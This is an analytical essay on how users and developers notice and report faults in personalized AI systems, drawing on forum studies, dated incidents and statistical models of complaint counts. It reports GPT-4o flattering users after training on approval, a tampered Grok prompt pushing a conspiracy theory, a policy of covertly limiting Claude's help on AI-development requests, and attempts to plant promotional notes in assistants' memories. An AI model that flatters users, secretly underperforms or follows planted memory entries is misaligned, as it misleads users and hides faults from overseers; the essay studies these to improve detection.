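*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 42,000 posts and comments from a forum for people with romantic AI companions, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. A third of the forum's discussions were reactions to model changes or strategies for coping with them. When a companion changed after an update, people generally saw the change as something done to it from outside. They described companions as "censored" or "lobotomized", and some said the company was refusing to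 let their companions speak.

These users have several advantages in recognizing a fault. They know in detail how the companion normally behaves, and some keep documents about its personality and their shared history. They also talk to others whose companions change at the same time. Some users move a companion to another company's model when an update spoils it. This is a rough test of whether the model is at fault, because the user's notes stay much the same while the model changes.

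Companion users also have unusually specific beliefs about personalization. They expect a companion to remember certain things and speak in a certain way, so sudden coldness contradicts what they believe. They resemble the believer in the worked example who thinks personalization is unlikely to produce the odd reply. But this protects them only against changes that break the pattern. A companion that slowly became more flattering might fit their expectations well.

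*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period, in 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people discussed their own romantic use of AI companions. The main topic was technical issues in 31% of the posts and rules and moderation in another 26%. When a companion's replies became shorter or less affectionate, posters often blamed an update or a stricter content filter.

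There were exceptions. One user whose character had started to behave coercively wondered whether they had caused this by listing "possessive" among its traits. This self-attribution may have been correct. Others described a companion's reduced interest in sex as a change in its personality, but Chang and colleagues attributed it to a filter. One person whom Lee and colleagues interviewed knew the cause was technical but still saw no reason to object, and excused "a lot of glitches" because the companion was "a digital entity".

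People who don't use AI for companionship also complain about changes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used language models to classify Reddit posts by topic and compared the 46 days before GPT-5's release with the 46 days after. The share of posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points, the share about downgraded versions by 7.4, and the share about inconsistent behavior by 5.9. Users complained of broken writing and coding routines, lost continuity of memory, and the loss of a familiar companion.

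This is strong evidence that many people will blame the product when it changes suddenly and visibly. The hypothesis is more plausible for small or gradual changes, which produce fewer posts for researchers to count. Even after GPT-5, researchers can't tell from the posts how many other users noticed a difference and attributed it to themselves. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-4o as the default model, which gave people a reason to be angry whether or not the new model was worse.

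### Suspicion can produce false alarms

Instead of personalization, many frequent users blame the company, which they believe is secretly making the product worse to save money or to censor it. This belief makes people quicker to report, because they see the cause as outside themselves. It can also lead them to see faults that aren't there.

A third person in the worked example starts out thinking that a fault is 40% probable, personalization 20% and chance 40%. After the same odd reply, this person should think a fault is about 84% probable. They would report it at once, and would be right if the developer had just released a bad update. But the same reply could also occur by chance when nothing had changed, and they would then send the same report with the same confidence.

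Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude 4.1 in August 2025, one user already suspected that the company would quietly make it worse and advised others to save screenshots as proof. Performance did get worse. Anthropic later acknowledged a bug that lasted from August 28 to 31, though the user could not have known about it when they wrote the warning.

After Anthropic marked the problem as resolved, another user insisted that Claude was still worse for them and many others, and found the company's denial more concerning than the bug. Some of the fault may have remained. Users who had just been proved right may also have started treating ordinary variation as further evidence of a fault. New weekly usage limits were annoying many of the same people at the time, which could have made them less forgiving.

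Users' beliefs about censorship are also better founded in some cases than in others. Some users accused xAI of censoring Grok 3, and the unapproved prompt change of February 2025 gave them some grounds for suspicion. A few users of companion chatbots thought that human moderators were influencing the replies in real time, but Chang and colleagues treat those moderators as imaginary. Such users may still be describing something odd that really happened, so a developer who dismisses a report because its explanation is implausible could miss the underlying fault.

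### The experiment that is still missing

There seems to be no experiment, at least among preprints posted since mid-2025, that varies whether people believe a system is personalized, gives them a faulty one, and measures how soon they report the fault. Existing studies each cover different parts of this test.

| Research | Changed people's belief in personalization? | Included a hidden fault or change? | Measured time to report? |
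|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with sham personalization | Yes | No | No |
| Experiments with hidden promotion | No | Yes | No |
| Bo and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Yun and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Tailored to you* | No, it changed the personalization itself | No | No |

The large trial in *Tailored to you* comes closest in scale. Participants rated the chatbot's responses as about equally appropriate whether or not it was personalized, and these ratings stayed steady over the five days. Real personalization did not make people noticeably more lenient or more critical. But the researchers had not planted any faulty replies, so the trial did not test whether participants would excuse a particular misbehavior.

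Comparing believers with skeptics in everyday life would not adequately replace the missing experiment. The Facebook study found that people who know the most about personalization tend to be heavier users. Heavier users have more chances to notice a change. Companion users believe strongly in personalization, but they also pay close attention and have a community that compares notes. A survey might therefore find that believers report faults sooner, even if the belief itself makes them slower to report.

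The experiment would have to be large, because only people who notice the fault can explain it away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 22% of participants in each group notice it, and that half of the skeptics who notice report it, compared with 35% of the believers who notice. Then 11% of all skeptics and 7.7% of all believers would report it. Researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold. Studies of 22 or 24 people can show that users sometimes blame themselves or mistake a hidden instruction for personality, but are far too small to show how many reports this prevents.

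Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether believing in personalization delays reports, or by how long. None of the users described here said they had kept quiet about a fault because they took it for personalization. But people who did so might never learn there had been a fault, so interviews and forums are poor places to look for them.

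## How quickly were faults in widely used systems reported?

No experiment has timed how long users take to report a fault, but several real faults are documented in dated posts, company statements and fixes. We can often use these dates to separate the reporting delay from the recognition delay, though only users who posted or spoke to reporters left a record of what they believed.

### Violent videos on Instagram, February 2025

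In late February 2025, Instagram began showing many people one violent video after another in Reels, its personalized feed of short videos. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* describes a cyclist whose feed was "typically dogs and bikes" until it filled with videos of people being killed. He let the reporter log in to his account and scroll for 15 minutes. A few videos showed dogs and bikes, but most of the rest were behind a "sensitive content" warning.

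News reports disagree about which day users reported the violent videos on Reels. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025) says users reported them on Tuesday, February 25, but later refers to videos they saw on Wednesday. The evidence for Wednesday, February 26, is stronger. CBS News gives that date for reports from users worldwide, and a school counselor in Utah told CBS that fourth graders were joking about what they had seen that day. A student who runs more than 40 pages of violent videos noticed old posts going viral on the 26th, and estimated that his accounts gained 200,000 followers. Tuesday may also be correct, though, since Tuesday evening in the United States is already Wednesday in Europe and Asia.

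Meta, which owns Instagram, said on Thursday, February 27, that it had fixed the error, according to *Meta fixes error that flooded Instagram Reels with violent videos* (Misra and Sriram, 2025). The apology came about one or two days after the first complaints. Meta did not disclose the cause or how many people were affected, so the exact start is unknown.

Some users first treated the videos as a problem with their own feed. TechSpot reports that they turned on the filter for sensitive content and reset their recommendations, but the videos returned after a few swipes. Marking videos "Not Interested" did not help either. We would expect these steps from someone with the control panel theory, who believes that their settings shape the feed. They also work as a rough test, because a feed that stays violent after a reset is probably not responding to the user's history.

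Other users asked strangers whether they had noticed the problem too. One who had counted around 70 murders in their feed wrote, "is anyone on Instagram noticing it?" Expecting a personalized feed may have delayed some of these users by a few hours, but they still found out that others had the same problem.

A fault may be harder to recognize when violent videos appear in a feed a few at a time. Users told CBS News that Instagram had shown them unwanted violent videos both before and after February 26, and CBS reporters identified more than 600 accounts posting such material. Meta allows some of it behind warning screens, so not every video is a fault. But a user who gets two brutal clips a week has no sudden change to point to, and may think Instagram is recommending them because the user once watched a street fight to the end.

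### An altered prompt in Grok, May 2025

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorized change made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". People on X noticed the same day, so the reporting delay was a matter of hours.

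Grok gave odd answers about "white genocide" for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and did not explain the episode until late on Thursday. If the odd answers stopped on Wednesday because xAI had intervened, the company recognized the fault well before it said so publicly. Outsiders can usually date only the public admission, so they may overestimate how long a company took to recognize a fault.

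Many people suspected Elon Musk of being involved in the change to Grok. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* recounts that Musk had shared a false claim about murdered white farmers the day before, and that Grok had corrected it when users asked. The article acknowledges that there is no proof he was involved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said only that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

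Personalization was never a convincing explanation for Grok's unprompted remarks about South African farmers. Grok answers publicly on X, where anyone can read its replies to other people. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok's reply also included a monologue about the farmers, and nothing in the podcast's history could plausibly explain it.

### Why users' approval hid GPT-4o's flattery

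OpenAI began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users began posting examples that weekend. In one described by Fortune, the chatbot encouraged someone who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". By Sunday OpenAI recognized that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's general instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took around 24 hours. Users therefore took at most three days to report the fault, and OpenAI accepted it within about a day of their complaints.

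OpenAI had missed the fault before release partly because it relied on users' approval both to train the model and to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

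As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose training compares an honest reply about a bad business plan with a flattering one and adds up two scores for each.

| | Primary score | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.80** | 0.65 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.75** |

Neither reply has changed, but giving more weight to approval makes the flattering one win. Training would then make replies like it more common.

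In its trial with a small group of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and how people used the product. These mostly measure whether people like a model, and the new signal had trained the model to be liked, so flattery could help it pass. A thumbs-up also records how someone feels about one reply, usually before they have acted on it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too, but none that it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy.

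Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. These testers are experienced model designers who know OpenAI's written standard for model behavior, which discourages sycophancy, and who talk to each new version at length. They could therefore dislike a reply that a user would enjoy. But their warning was vague. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI relied on test users' approval instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

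The quick complaints could have come from a small minority of users, even if most did not recognize the flattery. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in 100,000 had complained, that would have produced 5,000 complaints. Any users who attributed the praise to their own history may have been partly right, since OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

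### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic gives these dates for the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026:

| Change | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning after an idle period | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

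The delay is easiest to break down for the first change. Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March. If that means by March 10, users took at most six days to complain, and recognition delay made up at least 28 of the 34 days, or 82%. Some users may have waited longer for the fix because, according to VentureBeat's description of the product's changelog, the April 7 update restored the higher setting only for certain groups, such as business customers.

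Anthropic knew it had made this change and at first considered it a reasonable trade-off. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but ran much faster. Anthropic responded to complaints by making the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. It took the company a month to accept that the default was wrong.

Anthropic did not know about the idle-session bug, and its staff had trouble reproducing it. An internal-only experiment interfered with their attempts, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Each fault affected different sessions at different times, so the complaints together looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

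Anthropic found the short-reply instruction during this investigation, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Complaints about the earlier faults therefore helped uncover a later one. Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted examples it could reproduce.

Some users collected detailed evidence. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. It indicated that the tool had begun to read less before editing files and to stop too early more often. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that part of the evidence came from an update that hid the model's reasoning without reducing it. The analysis may have been wrong about some of the causes,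 but many of the symptoms it described matched the faults that Anthropic later confirmed.

Other evidence was weaker. On April 12, the testing group BridgeMind announced that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. An outside researcher pointed out that the earlier test had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, accuracy had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By Anthropic's dates, two of the faults had ended by April 12 and the third had not begun. The widely shared claim that Claude had got worse therefore rested largely on a flawed comparison, though users had been right about faults shortly before.

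Many users believed that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that recent outages and tighter usage limits encouraged this suspicion. The company denied degrading its models to meet demand. But on March 26 it had announced tighter limits for peak hours and introduced the idle-session bug, which it believes also used up people's allowances faster. Someone whose allowance suddenly ran out sooner could have been affected by either change or both.

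Anthropic published its full explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, of the AI company Sully.ai, complained that the Claude Code team and others had dismissed people's concerns, and that this could "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Users can therefore come to blame themselves after reporting a fault as well as before. If the developer denies the fault, a user who correctly blamed the product may start to doubt themselves and may be less inclined to report the next one.

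Users can also miss a decline because they are not watching the output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who said that quality drops are obvious in conversation but can stay hidden in automated work until several tasks later.

### ChatGPT's fondness for goblins, 2025–2026

ChatGPT gradually came to mention goblins and gremlins more often, and the increase was linked to a setting that users could choose. The fault was harmless, but it is closer than the other incidents to the kind that users might mistake for personalization.

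OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the model's overuse of "goblin" to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of the word had risen by 175%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

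Gizmodo reports that by the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, some users were complaining that the word "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI then traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

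During training, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors that mentioned creatures when the model used the Nerdy personality. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. Users who had chosen Nerdy could reasonably think they had asked for these metaphors, since its instructions called for playful language, but everyone else was seeing side effects of a setting they had not chosen.

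OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, about four months after it first measured the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and developed the habit too. Employees noticed it while testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

The slow response does not show that users stayed quiet because they thought the goblins were personalized. OpenAI does not say how people explained them. A single "little goblin" can be charming, so even a user who correctly blamed the model might not have thought it worth reporting. OpenAI also knew about the habit in November and did not treat it as urgent, so it was responsible for much of the delay.

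### Faults that no user reported

Lists of incidents like these omit faults that users never reported, unless someone else found them. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. It found them by examining links in email, not by following up complaints. Microsoft does not say how many attempts succeeded, and protections vary between assistants. If one did succeed, the user might have clicked the link weeks before the assistant recommended the company, and the recommendation would appear only in that user's account. There is no date for a first complaint, so the reporting delay cannot be calculated.

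People can also object to a hidden behavior they never noticed, because the developer disclosed it. Anthropic's published system card for Claude Fable 5 stated that the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the outcry was about this written policy, and that Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the limits visible. Without the disclosure, a researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed a difficult question or a badly worded prompt.

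Leaving out unreported faults can make users seem much faster at reporting than they are. Suppose 100 faults occur. Forty are sudden, and users report all of them within two days. The other 60 are gradual, and users report only six of them, after 90 days. A list of reported faults would contain 46 cases with a median delay of two days or less, and would omit the 54 faults that users never reported.

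This selection problem is especially serious for the personalization hypothesis, which predicts that some faults will never make the list because every affected user thinks the system has adapted to them and so doesn't complain. A better sample would start with faults that developers or outside researchers found without relying on user complaints, and then check whether any user had complained beforehand.

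### What the faster reports had in common

In the Instagram, Grok and GPT-4o cases, an obvious change affected many people at nearly the same time, and complaints appeared within three days. Reels is heavily personalized, so personalization does not by itself prevent quick reports. Flattery is usually pleasant, but users also reported GPT-4o's flattery quickly, perhaps because it was so exaggerated that some found it ridiculous or disturbing.

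A shared fault is also easier to identify when users can see each other's output. Grok's answers were public, and Instagram users could ask whether others were getting the same videos. Claude Code users mostly worked in private, on different tasks, and the faults did not affect all of them alike. They still complained early, but Anthropic found their reports harder to interpret.

These few incidents cannot show which characteristic matters most, because several characteristics usually occur together. For Claude Code, the table uses only the first change, because the complaints about it are the easiest to put dates on.

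| | Instagram Reels | Grok | GPT-4o | Claude Code: less reasoning | ChatGPT's goblins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Around February 26, 2025 | May 14, 2025 | April 24, 2025 | March 4, 2026 | By November 2025 |
| **First user reports** | February 25 or 26 | May 14 | By April 26–27 | Early March | Unclear; complaints by March 2026 |
| **Developer accepted the fault** | By February 27 | By May 15 | April 27 | April 7 | March 2026 |
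| **Fix** | By February 27 | Apparently May 14 | April 27–29 | From April 7 | Partial, from mid-March 2026 |
| **What users suspected** | Some tried their own settings first | Interference by Musk | A new, overly positive personality | Secret cost-cutting | Not recorded |
| **Onset** | Sudden | Sudden | Sudden | Sudden but modest | Gradual |
| **Visibility** | Obvious in the feed | Obvious in public replies | Obvious in extreme cases | Clearest over many tasks | Easy to see, easy to dismiss |
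| **Pleasant?** | No | No | Often | No | Sometimes |
| **Users affected at once** | Many, worldwide; number unknown | Many on X; number unknown | Potentially millions | Most Claude Code users | Mainly Nerdy users, then others |

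## How much can developers and overseers rely on user reports?

A developer that receives hundreds of complaints a day has to work out whether a fault has added to them. Each user who explains the fault away means one fewer report. These missing reports can have a disproportionate effect, because chance variation in the other complaints can hide a small increase for weeks.

### A model of the report count

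The number of extra reports that a fault produces each day depends on how many users get through each step:

extra reports = users × share exposed × share noticing × share blaming the system × share reporting.

Each percentage is a share of the people who reached the previous step. The numbers in this example are invented, although the 20% for noticing is close to the share of people who perceived bias when a shopping assistant openly pushed certain books.

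| Step | Share | People per day |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | | 1,000,000 |
| Receive faulty output | 2% | 20,000 |
| Notice that it is odd | 20% | 4,000 |
| Blame the system | 50% | 2,000 |
| Send a report | 1% | 20 |

Suppose the developer also gets 400 baseline complaints on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20. (When complaints arrive independently of each other, the standard deviation is the square root of the average.) A single day with 420 complaints is then unremarkable. Over several days, however, the extra reports add up faster than the chance variation does. After d days the fault has added 20d reports, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to 20√d. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

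20d / 20√d = √d.

It reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after 9 days.

Now suppose that more users put the odd output down to personalization, so that only 25% of those who notice it blame the system. The fault then produces 10 extra reports a day, the excess is √d / 2 standard deviations, and the developer has to wait 36 days. In general, if a fault adds r reports a day, the baseline has a daily standard deviation of σ, and the developer wants an excess of z standard deviations, the wait is

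d = (zσ / r)².

The wait varies with the inverse square of r, so halving any of the shares halves r and makes the wait four times as long. Even a modest effect of belief can therefore matter. In the earlier example of an experiment, believers who noticed a fault were 30% less likely than skeptics to report it. If all users were like the believers instead of the skeptics, the wait would roughly double, from 9 days to 18.

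### Where the inverse-square rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the developer knows the exact average number of baseline complaints, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from past data. An average taken over 30 earlier days has a standard error of 20/√30, or about 3.7 complaints a day, and this error does not shrink however long the developer waits after the fault begins. With 20 extra reports a day, it lengthens the wait from 9 days to 13. With 10 extra reports a day, the excess never reaches the threshold of three standard errors, because the error in the baseline alone keeps that threshold above about 11 complaints a day.

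The rule also assumes that complaints arrive independently and that the fault adds the same number every day. Real complaints come in bursts, after an outage or a widely shared post. If bursts double the daily standard deviation to 40, the two waits become 36 and 144 days. If the fault adds complaints gradually, a developer that keeps updating its baseline may come to treat the slow rise as normal.

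A distinctive complaint, such as one about monologues on South African farmers, is much easier to detect because almost nobody makes it when a chatbot is working properly. If the developer investigates after 10 matching reports, the wait is 10/r days, where r is the number of matching reports per day. That is half a day at 20 reports a day and one day at 10, so halving the share of users who blame the system only doubles the wait. Sorting complaints by topic can bring some of this advantage to less unusual faults. If flattery normally draws 4 complaints a day with a standard deviation of 2, and all 20 extra reports concern flattery, the excess is 10 standard deviations on the first day.

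*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar inverse-square bound for the related problem of detecting whether a system harms one group more than others. The method compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. The number of reports needed is at most roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the amount by which the group's share of reports exceeds a chosen threshold. With this method, someone can check the count after every new report and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas repeating the three-standard-deviation check each day would produce more and more false alarms over time.

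The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the threshold set at twice a group's share of vaccinated people, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. Used in real time, it would have flagged them between February 22 and March 28, 2021. It needed so few reports partly because the researchers looked only at those that mentioned myocarditis, which doctors' case studies had already drawn attention to.

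This method can completely miss a group that under-reports. Suppose a fault harms a fifth of users twice as often as everyone else, but these users are half as likely to report it each time because they think it is personalization. They will then send a fifth of the reports, the same share as if the fault affected everyone equally.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

Posts on the forum r/ChatGPT give an idea of how common baseline complaints are. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 by topic. Of these, 3.0% mentioned a recent decline in quality, or nearly four a day on average. Some of these complaints were about real declines, so the true baseline is probably lower.

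A large, visible change stands out against this background even without a statistical test. In the week after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, posts on the forum rose from the usual 125 a day to about 700. Of these posts, 27.2% expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported lost conversations.

Smaller increases in complaints are ambiguous because the baseline can change. If a price rise leads an extra 20 people a day to complain, it produces the same count as the fault in the example. Waiting longer makes the developer more confident that complaints have risen but does not identify the cause. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in spring 2026, when it announced tighter usage limits on the same day that it introduced one of the Claude Code bugs.

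A developer can compare complaints with the dates of its own updates, which outsiders usually can't do. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that a company collecting reports on its own product knows when it changed something and can gather more data, but may choose to ignore the results. A regulator or nonprofit can put pressure on the company but knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain.

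### Misbehavior that earns approval

Misbehavior that pleases users draws few complaints and may draw praise. In the model's example, 20,000 people receive the faulty output each day and 20 report it. If the fault is flattery and 1% of recipients press the thumbs-up button, the developer gets ten approving ratings for every complaint. OpenAI relied on this kind of approval, which helped the flattering version of GPT-4o pass its tests.

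Some groups of users rarely complain in the r/ChatGPT posts. Among posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, 20% told a story of its positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts, and only 1.0% mentioned a recent decline in quality. ChatGPT may well have helped many of these people, but users it was flattering might have written much the same thing, so developers and overseers can't use the praise to tell good support from flattery. Emotionally involved users do sometimes complain, though, and 6.6% of posts about ChatGPT as a companion mentioned a decline, more than twice the overall rate.

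Developers can learn something from praise if they track how it changes. The r/ChatGPT researchers designed a monitor that tracks how common each topic is and raises an alert when a topic grows more than expected by chance. Based on past posts, it would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, almost six months before OpenAI released the flattering update. A similar test of posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have raised an alert around the same time.

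However, the researchers chose these topics with hindsight, and some versions of the test never raised an alert. An increase in people using a chatbot for therapy is also not a fault in itself. But the alert would have given OpenAI a reason to examine how the model treated those people, which a count of complaints would not have done.

### Output that nobody else sees

Many useful complaints come from people who are not the victims. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, by Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, describes this in advertising, where regulators have traditionally relied on complaints. People who are unlikely to be taken in by an advertisement might report it because they know others who could be. For example, a financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report a fashion advertisement that exploits teenagers'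 worries about their bodies.

Targeting removes these bystanders. The adviser may never see the fraudulent advertisement, because the software shows it only to people in financial difficulty. Readers of a printed newspaper know that everyone with a copy sees the same advertisements, but readers of the online edition cannot assume this. Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context "epistemic fragmentation". It differs from a filter bubble, in which people see too narrow a range of material, because someone can see a wide variety of advertisements and still not know what anyone else sees.

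When personalization shows people different advertisements, those who see a harmful one are the least likely to complain about it. People who share a sexist stereotype may not recognize the harm in a car advertisement that uses it and is shown only to them. People who enjoy gambling may appreciate advertisements that exploit their habit. Personalization also hides omissions, since someone who never sees advertisements for well-paid jobs has nothing to report. Explaining to each user why they saw a particular advertisement would not solve this, because the explanation would not show what other people received.

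The argument is conceptual and concerns advertising, but the authors expect it to apply wherever software personalizes what people see. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends it to individualized predictions in areas such as healthcare and insurance. Chatbots are an even clearer case because they write a new reply for each user in private, so a politically slanted answer may reach only people who don't object to the slant.

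Users can partly overcome fragmentation by posting the responses they receive, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. But Dai and colleagues argue that this fault was unusually well suited to social media because it affected people with all kinds of interests and was easy to illustrate with a funny or alarming screenshot. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions in long conversations with ChatGPT. Some cases had gone on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. Dai and colleagues suspect that these stories had less effect partly because readers saw them as individual tragedies, whereas a screen full of similar flattering replies looked like a fault in the product.

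### Unreported drug side effects

Researchers have measured how much harm from drugs goes unreported, but AI lacks such measurements. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects, and researchers can compare the number of reports with the number of side effects they find by monitoring patients. For example, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold of two eye medicines with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a monitoring study.

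Most drug side effects go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Over six years, Canada's national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The reporting rate probably also varies. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, it may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions, so it is risky to multiply the number of reports by a fixed factor to estimate the true total.

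Patients' reasons for not reporting drug side effects resemble some of the reasons chatbot users might have for not reporting misbehavior. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. Ten found what the review calls ignorance, which includes failing to recognize a symptom as a side effect and not knowing that patients can report one. Six found complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market. Some patients did not report a reaction because they had expected it, much as a user might not report misbehavior they attribute to personalization.

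The example assumes that only one in 1,000 people exposed to a chatbot fault reports it. If 6% did, the example's 20,000 people would send 1,200 reports a day, and the developer would see the increase immediately. We can't say which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody monitors chatbot users the way medical researchers monitor patients, so there is no count of actual faults to compare with the reports.

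The comparison fails in other ways too. The 94% figure mainly describes health professionals, who see many patients and have some idea of what is unusual. A developer can also change a chatbot between one report and the next, while a batch of tablets stays the same after a patient takes it home. But AI developers often have better records of use than drug regulators have. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups Claude conversations by topic, so the company can look for patterns in how people use the model without waiting for complaints.

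### What fixed-prompt tests catch

In a fixed-prompt test, a tester sends a system the same questions at intervals to see whether its answers change. The tester can collect as many answers as the budget allows, and the result does not depend on whether users notice the change, blame the system or report it.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, developed a way to detect whether a provider has changed the model behind its service. They had language models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured simple features of each text, such as its length and emotional tone. They then used a statistical test to compare the distributions of these features in two batches. To see how small a change they could detect, they mixed texts from two OpenAI models in different proportions. With 11,000 texts per batch, the test detected a 3% difference in the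 mixture from word count alone 97% of the time, but never a 2% difference. With 22,000 texts per batch, it detected a 2% difference 84% of the time, but never a 1% difference.

They also simulated tampering by adding a line to the hidden instructions of Meta's Llama 3 that described the model as the saddest ever but also told it to ignore this description. Individual book reviews still looked normal, but across 3,000 reviews the average sentiment score fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test easily detected the change. But the method needs thousands of texts, and the experiments used models that are now old.

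Much smaller tests can detect larger changes. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. They scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 possible reforms. The answers were mostly stable, but three services changed during the month:

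- **Claude Sonnet 5** reported a different cutoff date for its knowledge on six days. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less controversial. It briefly returned to normal on a day in the middle of this period.
- **Mistral's chatbot** became less confident and gave milder scores after the company moved the account to a new version of the product. Its comments became three to four times as long. In the interface, the change appeared mainly as a renamed option.
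- **Claude Opus 5** gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor was released. At one effort setting, the share of actions that it scored as zero rose to 14%, from no more than 2.5% at other times. It returned to normal on the day of the release, and Anthropic had documented no change that would explain the episode.

These examples show how much can change without users having much chance to notice. Vasilyev does not show that any of the changes was a fault, and more neutral answers about presidents might even be an improvement.

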